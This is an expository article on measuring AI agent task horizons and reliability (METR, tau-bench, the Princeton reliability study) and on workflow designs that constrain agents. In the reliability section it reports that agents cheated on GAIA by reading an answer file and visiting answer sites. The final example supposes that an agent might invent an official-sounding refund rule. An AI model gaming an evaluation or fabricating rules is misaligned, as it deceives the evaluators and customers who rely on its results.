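So a lower *k* improves the outlook for very long tasks but worsens it for anyone who needs high reliability. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a *k* close to the human value because its 80% horizon was so far below its 50% horizon. Hamilton's fit instead gave it about the same *k* as other agents, which left Ord "pretty puzzled", though estimates for any single model are noisy.

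The 50-second figure is too uncertain to rely on. Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's, and METR's fitted slightly better. The two are similar where most of the data lie, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. To choose between them, METR would have to measure failure rates of around 1% on very short tasks. Telling 99% success from 97% takes a few hundred independent runs, and repeated runs of one task are far from independent, since they mostly all succeed or all fail. At such low failure rates, a handful of tasks with unclear instructions or faulty marking could also decide the result. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that the 50% success threshold in METR's plot is a low bar and that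 data at 95% or 99% don't exist.

### Does the hazard really fall during a task?

A mix of easy and hard tasks made *p*ⁿ too pessimistic in the previous section. It can also make a constant hazard look like a declining one. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half have a half-life of 64 hours, with a constant hazard in each group. Average success is then 45% on 16-hour tasks and 25% on 64-hour tasks, with almost all the successes on 64-hour tasks coming from the group with the longer half-life. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at 16 hours would give only 4% at 64 hours.

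Ord raised this possibility in the original essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it is quite general. A mix of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant or even a rising hazard, can produce exactly the same curve as a declining hazard, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

Zhao therefore turned to METR's repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, even when tasks differ in difficulty. None of the main analyses of the repeated runs showed a declining hazard, and for the five models with the longest horizons in METR's original data, they pointed to a rising one. The revised tasks also pointed to a rising hazard for most of the ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed on people.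 The test also assumes that a long task is like a longer stretch of a short one, which METR's data can't confirm.

A *k* of 0.6 still describes reasonably well how average success falls with task length, but it is poor evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail after surviving the first few hours. Sinha and colleagues, who did track errors turn by turn in their running-total experiment, found that accuracy got worse. Testing this directly would require repeated runs of the same task at several lengths.

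### Are all doublings equal?

Equal doublings of the horizon on the plot can also represent different amounts of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing the relationship to curve, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

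Their estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the METR-style baseline on all 12 of their measures, although the improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. Leading models crossed much of this flat stretch during 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes, and o1, released that December, had one of 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in horizons since 2024 was therefore probably easier to achieve than it looks.

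The re-analysis doesn't challenge the exponential trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted a plain ability score instead of time, the result was almost identical to METR's plot. METR may therefore be tracking ability well but converting it into hours less well. They also warn that the relation between time and difficulty may not hold beyond about 30 hours, the upper limit of the older tasks. Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. They cite METR's attempt to repeat the method on video understanding, which found only a low correlation between human time and success.

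### Benchmark hours and workplace minutes

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's plot, and forecasts that extend it, badly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. Naam puts the 80%-success horizon at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

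METR had not measured these models, so Naam estimated their 80% horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five-point increase in the index. Extending that pattern gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's workplace figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. Both ratios therefore compare workplace records with an extrapolation.

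Google DeepMind published its data for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but OpenAI has published more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

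A rough check is to fit a METR-style curve through the two October figures, placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The curve reaches 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The March figures give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. Two points are too few to establish a curve, and the 80% values are extrapolated far beyond them. But if the pattern is right, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of more than two and a half in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. That would support Naam's further claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. It would also mean that a good part of the gap's apparent size comes from the choice of 80%.

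This is probably because task length explains less about success at work than on a benchmark. An agent that is good at watching a training run but bad at serving code still fails at short serving tasks. If a fifth of all requests were impossible for reasons unrelated to length, an agent could never succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks. Naam tries to account for this by adjusting for unclear requests, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

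Measured task length also depends on who is timed. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers new to the problem, and Naam reports that METR thought a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours could then take one hour for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code. Dividing by ten would shrink Naam's ratios to about three and four, a much smaller gap but still a real one.

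METR has not claimed that its horizons carry over to ordinary jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance and objects to its small, unrepresentative sample of people. It also quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR repeated the point in a report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic's internal progress, warning that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate real improvement. Two weeks later, METR added open-ended tasks to try to measure what the older ones missed. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and mostly criticizes people who read the plot as a forecast for the workplace.

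OpenAI agrees that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, Newsroom America reports. Its agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six newer models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

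## Does an agent that can do a task do it every time?

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, so two agents with the same horizon can behave very differently when given the same task twice. Suppose one agent always solves 8 of 10 tasks and always fails the other two, while another has an 80% chance of solving each of the ten. Both average 80%, but if each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds on all five runs for 80% of the tasks, while the second does so for only about 33% (0.8⁵) on average.

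A company could use the steady agent by giving someone else the two tasks it fails. It can't do that with the erratic agent, which might fail any task on any day. But if a checker can pick out a correct answer from five attempts, the erratic agent is better, since it solves almost every task at least once.

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and benchmarks usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is whether the agent succeeds repeatedly, copes with small changes, gives warning when it may fail and avoids severe harm. Of the two measures in the example, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed.

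### Customer service, run eight times

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a simulation of customer service. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a written brief that the agent never sees, so the agent has to ask what the customer wants. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Software marks the attempt as a success only if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. This check is quick and objective, but it misses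 some mistakes, such as returning the bottle without asking for confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy.

The brief and the starting database are identical on every run, so results differ only because the two models word their messages differently. Pass^k is meaningful only if each brief allows just one correct outcome. Otherwise, an agent could fail because the customer made a different choice. The team ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, then looked for ambiguity in the tasks that had little or no success.

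If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C counts the ways to choose a group. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no failure, so pass^4 is 21%. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

In June 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on retail, the share of tasks it completed in all eight attempts, was about 25%. This would have been 2% if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. The actual figure was in between because GPT-4o nearly always solved some tasks but solved many others only sometimes.

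The airline figure partly reflects faults in the test. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists problems with 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions.

Researchers have since extended the design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds technical support for a telecoms company, where both the customer and the agent can use tools. τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities and has 218 tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and remote healthcare. *CAST* (2026) still scores τ-trait with pass^k. In a 2026 comparison on τ²-bench's airline tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, about 80%. That figure comes from one representative run, so it doesn't show how often the model repeats its successes.

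### The Princeton study

Pass^k mixes capability with reliability, because an agent that fails every task every time scores zero although it is perfectly consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately. They took four dimensions of reliability from the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divided them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 165 public GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

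**Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. The protocol runs each task five times. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of the runs of a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all *T* tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the steady agent in the opening example would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. The team also measured whether the agent chose similar actions from run to run, took them in a similar order and used similar amounts of time and money.

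The first preprint's formula for this measure overestimated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero, and the published consistency figures were too low. The current figures, on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, use the corrected formula. The team also found that agents had been able to cheat on GAIA. One file they could open contained the answers, and some agents went straight to websites that host them. The current results come from a harness that blocks these routes.

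Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The team set it to zero for the models that allowed it, but runs still differed. Rounding errors in a model's arithmetic vary with factors such as how busy the server is, and they can occasionally change a word.

**Robustness** is how much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. The team had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. In other runs they renamed database fields or changed the format of times, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They also made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts and server errors.

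**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence predicts whether it succeeded. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if its ratings match its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. But an agent that rates every task at 70 and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help users choose which results to check. The team therefore also measured discrimination, which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent gave the success the higher rating. Random ratings would score about 0.5.

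**Safety** here means only how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm those violations cause. GPT-4o checked the record of each attempt for violations such as charging the wrong amount, skipping an identity check or cancelling a booking without permission. The overall reliability score averages the other three dimensions and leaves safety out, because an average could hide a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a company's database.

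### What improved and what barely did

The table compares an early model with two recent ones. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages, and the GAIA figures come from the same site's *Benchmark* page.

| Measure | Test | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | τ-bench | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
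| | GAIA | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | τ-bench | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | GAIA | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | τ-bench | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| | GAIA | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | τ-bench | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | GAIA | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | τ-bench | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| | GAIA | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Calibration improved most. Older models were badly overconfident, while recent ones, especially Anthropic's, estimate their overall success rate fairly well. Recent models also break far fewer rules in customer service, although incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

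Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA almost doubled, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. A task lowers this score only if its runs have different outcomes, so 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 got at least about 40% of the questions right on some runs and wrong on others. Claude 3 Haiku has one of the highest consistency scores on GAIA because it fails nearly every question every time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task, but weaker models also have more tasks that they always fail, which raises their consistency scores.

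Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, their compute use also varied widely between runs of the same question, which makes costs hard to predict.

Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse at it. A user of an agent with poor discrimination may know that about a third of its answers are wrong without knowing which ones. The team suggests that success is easier to predict on τ-bench because the agent has a limited set of actions and the simulated customer responds to them. On GAIA, the agent has to decide for itself how to search the open web.

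Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more than technical faults did. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy after rewording, and most kept nearly all of it when tools failed. But the fault test was mild. The probabilities in the team's published pseudocode imply that only about 2% of calls end in an error the agent has to handle. One call in five runs into a fault, and the harness tries up to three times to recover before it passes an error to the agent.

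Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. One of the paper's sample rewrites of an airline request turns three checked bags into three bags in total. If an agent books the wrong number of checked bags after reading that version, the error isn't evidence that it is brittle. The sample does come from a stronger rewording setting than the one used for the main results.

### Small tests and a single harness

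Twenty-six airline tasks are too few to show small differences between models. The paper describes five runs per task, but the τ-bench percentages in its table fit three runs. If there were three, runs disagreed on 7 tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, 6 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for GPT-5.5, so each improvement in consistency is a difference of one task. GAIA's 165 questions give firmer results, but the two benchmarks together cover a small part of what people ask agents to do. The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover the stronger models released since.

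The reliability study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the choice of harness can affect scores a great deal. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code harness, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. It scored 33% with the general-purpose harness that the reliability study used for GAIA, according to the site's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. Some of the gap may be due to a few grading errors that the team corrected by hand, which Princeton University's *HAL* page describes. These scores measure accuracy, but a harness that changes accuracy this much could well change consistency too. The team plans to repeat the reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

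The safety results depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than most of those it was judging. It can miss violations or flag ones that didn't happen. The team lists human-checked safety measures as future work.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that more capable models could make separate work on reliability unnecessary, but only near perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Until agents approach that level, two with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user, since one may be steady and the other erratic.

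The team's data support the objection more than their summary suggests. More capable agents have so far been more reliable by the team's overall measure. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton University tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On GAIA alone, it is about 0.76.

Part of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated, though. It measures predictability with the Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an agent reports 90% confidence on every task, its Brier score is 0.35 at 20% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, even though its confidence ratings don't help tell good answers from bad in either case. Predictability also varies more between agents than consistency or robustness does,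 so it strongly influences the overall ranking.

Outcome consistency alone has a correlation of only about 0.43 with accuracy. Very weak agents lower this figure because they fail consistently, and without Claude 3 Haiku it is about 0.66. Accuracy also sets a minimum for consistency. An agent that averages 80% can't score below 0.36, and the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Consistency must therefore rise eventually as agents become more capable, but agents with middling accuracy can still differ widely. Two agents on the tracker with accuracies of 50% and 53% have outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.73.

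The accuracy an agent needs depends on the job. If a person reviews every result, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be a useful assistant. For unsupervised work with high stakes, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day would get 100 wrong each day at 99% accuracy, but only one wrong every ten days at 99.999%.

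They concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within about three years. They don't expect this, because they think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. In the newer data, reliability still lags accuracy in how much of the gap to a perfect score has closed. Between the lowest and highest scores on the tracker, the failure rate falls by a factor of about four, from 83% to 20%, while the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score falls by a factor of 2.4, from 0.31 to 0.13.

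Reliability engineers ask for more than a high score of either kind. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence may no longer hold if someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. Rabanser and colleagues agree that their own measures fall short of this standard, and offer them as a starting point because nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent or what conditions it should handle. The definition of failure can change the result. If an agent detected that it lacked support for a conclusion and passed the task to a person, Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour, but it would count as a failure on most τ-bench tasks.

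## How did builders constrain agents from 2024 on?

From early 2024, many builders stopped letting the model run the whole task. They fixed the order of steps in ordinary code, used the model for the steps that needed language, and required a check or a person's approval before any action that was hard to undo.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop: "The kettle I bought last week leaks. I'd like my money back." The shop, which is invented, refunds faulty goods for 30 days after delivery, and a member of staff must approve any refund above £200. An open-ended agent gets the message and has tools for looking up orders, searching the policy, paying refunds and sending emails. A good run looks like this:

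| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the customer's orders | Two kettles, one delivered last week for £40 and one in March for £35 |
| 2 | Search the policy for "faulty" | Refunds within 30 days of delivery |
| 3 | Pay a refund of £40 | Payment made |
| 4 | Email the customer | Email sent |

Only the model's judgement keeps the steps in this order. On another run, the agent might refund the March kettle, or promise a refund before reading the policy. If the payment tool times out at step 3, the agent might call it again and pay twice. In 2024, GPT-4o often completed a τ-bench retail task on one run and failed it on another.

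### The reasons builders gave

Some builders had abandoned open-ended loops even earlier. In spring 2023, the founder of Gumloop built a website that ran AutoGPT for people who couldn't install it. The founder estimates that 95% of users' requests had no chance of success, and recalls users paying $12 for an agent to repeat the same Google search. The company switched to pipelines in which users defined each step and AI handled only the steps that needed it. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is consistent with AutoGPT's poor scores on GAIA.

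LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024), the post that launched a library of that name on 17 January, gives a similar reason. An AutoGPT-style loop is simple to write but leaves nearly every decision to the model, and LangChain had found that teams putting agents into production often needed "more control", such as making an agent always call a particular tool first or use different prompts at different stages. The library also let developers choose where a program could loop. LangChain's existing "chains" could only run forwards, so a program that searched a document store and found nothing useful couldn't go back and search again.

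That month Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, described a fixed procedure for solving competitive programming problems. Each problem has a long description and some public tests, which pair an input with the correct output. About 200 hidden tests decide whether a solution is right. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model restates the problem in bullet points and explains why each public test has the output it does.
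2. It describes two or three possible solutions and ranks them.
3. It writes six to eight more tests, then writes them out again with any corrections.
4. It writes code, which the harness runs on some of the tests. This repeats until an attempt passes or the attempts run out, in which case the harness keeps the one with the closest output.
5. The harness runs that code on the public tests and then on the model's own tests, and the model tries to fix each failure.

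Some of the model's tests are wrong, and changing correct code to pass a wrong test makes the code worse. The procedure therefore treats every test the code has already passed as an anchor, and accepts a fix only if the new code still passes all of these tests.

With five attempts per problem, GPT-4 solved 19% of the 107 validation problems from a single well-designed prompt and 44% with AlphaCodium. On the 165 test problems, the figures were 12% and 29%. AlphaCodium used 15 to 20 model calls per attempt, or about 100 for five attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The baseline was also a single prompt, not an open-ended agent. Ridnik and colleagues saw no significant improvement from chains of prompts that didn't run and repair the code, which suggests that the tests contributed more to the gain than the fixed order of steps.

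Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued more broadly for letting models revise their work in the company's newsletter, The Batch, on 20 March 2024. He compared asking a model for a finished answer in one go to asking a person to type an essay without using backspace. His team had collected published results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With a single prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%. GPT-3.5 scored up to 95.1% inside an "agent loop", but that figure is the best of several teams' results, and Ridnik and colleagues consider HumanEval too simple to be a good test.

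Ng recommended four designs: reflection, in which the model criticises its own work; tool use; planning, in which the model writes and carries out its own plan; and collaboration between several agents. A week later, The Batch described an agentic workflow as prompting a model several times so that it can build up to a better answer. Because they include the planning design, Ng's "agentic workflows" cover systems that Anthropic would call agents. Ng was arguing for more than one pass over the work, which can still leave the model a lot of freedom.

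AutoGPT moved from open-ended loops to constrained workflows in September 2024. In *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, Richards (2024) announced a product in which an agent is "essentially an automated workflow" that the user assembles from blocks. A block might send an email, call a language model or choose between two branches, and an agent need not contain any AI. Richards says that constraints make execution reliable and predictable, but offers no measurements. The team stopped maintaining the security of the original program, which is now called AutoGPT Classic. Later release notes list an orchestrator block and an introduction for new users that begins with "Autopilot", so the product has since moved partly back toward open-ended agents.

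In December 2024 Anthropic advised developers to use the simplest design that works and to add complexity only when it measurably improves results. For many applications, a single model call with retrieved documents and examples is enough. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, because workflows are predictable, and agents for problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. It warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

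OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from April 2025, is more favorable to agents. It recommends them for work, such as approving refunds, that has resisted ordinary automation because it involves exceptions, free text or rules too complicated to maintain. Most of OpenAI's constraints set limits around the loop and let the model choose the steps inside it. They include a maximum number of turns, extra checks on risky tools and human approval for some actions. OpenAI also uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that serves a user's goal, whether a developer or the model chooses them, so some of its apparent disagreements with Anthropic are only differences in terminology.

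These documents are based mostly on their publishers' experience with customers, and the publishers had products to sell. The next section covers controlled comparisons.

### The same refund as a workflow

A workflow for the leaking kettle could have five steps:

1. A model reads the message and returns a category (refund, delivery, technical help or other), the product and the approximate date of purchase.
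2. Code finds the matching order, confirms that nobody has already refunded it, counts the days since delivery and works out the amount. If two orders match, it asks the customer which one.
3. A model drafts a reply from those facts.
4. If the amount is above £200, a person sees the message, the order and the draft, and approves or rejects them.
5. Code pays the refund and sends the reply.

The model now has to get two steps right, compared with four for the open-ended agent. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent and the code has no bugs, the success rate rises from 81% to 90%. The model can still misread the message, but it can't skip the policy or choose the amount, and it can't pay anyone because it has no payment tool.

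### Five ways to arrange the calls

Anthropic's guide describes five workflow patterns. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the one before, and code between the calls can act as a gate. A gate after step 3 might compare the amount in the draft with the amount the code calculated and reject the draft if they differ, so the error doesn't pass unnoticed into later steps. Splitting the job also makes each call easier, but the customer has to wait for one call after another, and a badly written gate will reject good drafts. Chains also handle backtracking badly. If the drafting call reveals that the customer wanted a replacement, the program can't return to step 1 unless a developer has built a way back. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later and longer guide, advises against sequential workflows for work that needs backtracking.

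Step 1 of the refund workflow also routes requests, using a classifier to send each type of request to its own prompt, tools and process. Without routing, one prompt has to handle every type, and a change that improves refunds can make technical help worse. Routing can also save money by sending easy questions to a smaller model. But it only works if the classification is accurate. If the classifier mistakes a refund request for a technical question, the customer gets advice about seals and limescale, and the later steps can't correct the mistake.

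Developers run calls in parallel in two ways. They can divide a job into independent parts, for example by having one call draft the reply while another screens the customer's message for abuse. This saves time and gives each call a single task. Or they can run the same call several times and take a vote. If three calls classify the refund message independently and each is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. A more cautious shop could require all three to agree. It would almost never act on a wrong classification, but it would send about 14% of messages to a person. Voting triples the cost of the step, and it doesn't help if all three calls make the same mistake.

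Parallel calls also need a rule for combining contradictory results, and Anthropic advises against them when they would change the same record without reliable coordination. For example, two calls might both pay the same refund. By default, OpenAI's software runs safety checks alongside the main agent and interrupts the agent if a check fails. This keeps replies fast but creates a similar weakness, because a payment could go out before the check finishes. OpenAI's guide separately suggests pausing for checks before high-risk actions, and a refund would need such a pause.

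An orchestrator is the central model, mentioned in the first section, that splits a job among other model calls, known as workers. A customer might complain in one email about a leaking kettle, a missing toaster and a double charge. The orchestrator could assign one worker to each problem and write a single reply. A fixed chain would fail because its developer couldn't know how many problems an email would contain. However, the extra calls cost money, and the orchestrator can overlook the double charge or give two workers the same problem.

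In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the two repeat until the result is good enough. An evaluator could check the refund reply for promises that the policy doesn't allow. This catches errors that show up on a second reading, but it at least doubles the number of calls. The two calls may also miss the same errors if they use the same model. Anthropic recommends the pattern when the criteria are clear, a person's feedback would visibly improve the result, and a model can give that kind of feedback. AlphaCodium's version is stronger because it runs code against tests, which gives evidence from outside the model.

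The patterns constrain the model to very different degrees. In a chain, the model controls only the content of each step, while in a router it chooses one path from a list. When the model acts as an evaluator, its judgments also affect how many rounds the work takes. An orchestrator chooses the subtasks at run time, so a team that adopts one to escape the problems of AutoGPT can still end up with a bad plan. According to Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents*, sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer designs cover the great majority of production uses the company has seen; the list does not include orchestrators.

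### Limits on what each step can do

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and can move between them only along listed paths. LangGraph builds one as a graph. Each node is a function or a model call, and all the nodes read and update a shared record called the state. For the refund, the state would hold the message, the order, the amount and whether a person had approved the refund. Some edges always lead to the same next node. A conditional edge runs a function, which can itself be a model call, and uses the result to select the next node from a table of permitted ones.

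If every path to the payment node passes through the policy check, the program can't pay before it has checked. A loop can still run forever if it never reaches an exit, so LangChain reminds developers to make sure their cycles end. The main drawback is that developers must foresee every transition. According to OpenAI's guide, defining every branch, loop and condition in advance becomes cumbersome as a process grows more complex.

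A schema specifies the form of a model's output, such as a category from a list of four, an order number and a date. The harness can reject output that doesn't fit, or the service running the model can rule out invalid text as the model writes. This prevents the failure that gave Vicuna a score of zero on WebShop, where the harness couldn't read its replies. But output can have the right form and still be false. An eight-digit order number may belong to somebody else, and if no category fits and the list has no "other", the model has to choose a wrong one.

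The output format can also make the work harder. JSON, a common format for structured data, puts text inside double quotation marks, so a model writing code in it has to put a backslash before every double quotation mark in the code. Ridnik and colleagues used YAML, which avoids this problem by relying on indentation instead.

Restricting an agent's tools keeps it from choosing the wrong one. OpenAI has seen some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns news into podcasts and submits the files to GitHub. Its agent first used a general set of GitHub tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside software. The agent chose tools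 inconsistently, guessed at their settings and failed in ways the team couldn't reproduce. Rewriting the instructions didn't fix this, but giving the agent one purpose-built function did.

Bandara and colleagues also recommend taking the model out of any step that needs no language reasoning, such as writing to a database or creating a timestamp. Payment in the refund workflow is one such step. However, an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, even when a case calls for it. Sometimes developers can avoid this trade-off by improving a tool. Anthropic's coding agent kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to its current folder, so the developers changed the tool to require full locations, and the mistakes stopped.

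Limits on steps and spending stop the kind of run that cost Gumloop's users $12. OpenAI recommends capping the number of turns and handing over to a person after too many retries or actions. A limit doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed, and one that's too low ends runs that were going well. A limit can also leave a job half finished, for example with a refund paid but no email sent, so whoever takes over needs a record of what the agent has already done.

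A checkpoint is a saved copy of the program's state. LangChain describes saving state, along with loops, as the main use of LangGraph. If the server fails after the policy check, the refund program can load the last checkpoint and continue. Without one, it would have to start again and might repeat steps that had already taken effect. Checkpoints require storage and add some delay, and they don't fully prevent double payment. If the server fails after the refund is paid but before the program saves its state, the restarted program will try to pay again. The developer can prevent a second payment by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment service refuse repeated references.

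A developer's notes on LangGraph, jbcodeforce (2024), point out that saved state also makes human approval practical. The program can stop at step 4 on Friday evening and continue when somebody approves the refund on Monday. Users don't have to watch it run, as they did with the original AutoGPT. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It also suggests sending large refunds, payments and order cancellations to a person until the agent has earned more trust. AutoGPT (2025) added a review block and a "Safe Mode" switch that covers a whole graph.

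Human approval can catch an irreversible mistake before it happens, but it takes staff time. If a shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing all of them takes about 33 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the 5% above £200 takes less than two hours, but nobody checks the other 950, so the shop has to accept the risk of mistakes on small sums.

### A request the workflow can't handle

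In May, another customer writes: "The kettle I bought in March leaked, so you sent me a new one last week. That one leaks too. I'd like my money back."

The model correctly classifies this as a refund request. The code then finds two possible orders and asks the customer which one they mean. If the customer picks the March kettle, which cost £35, the code refuses the refund because the 30 days have run out. If they pick the replacement that arrived last week, the code approves a refund of £0 because the replacement's price in the database is zero. Either way, the model writes a polite email to tell them the result. Nobody at the shop notices, because the amount is below £200 and every step has worked as designed.

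The open-ended agent can do better because it can read the notes on both orders, work out that one kettle replaced the other, and search the policy for rules on replacements. If the policy restarts the 30 days when a replacement arrives, the agent refunds £35. If the policy doesn't mention replacements, the agent might ask a member of staff. It might also make up an official-sounding rule and use it to pay or refuse the refund.

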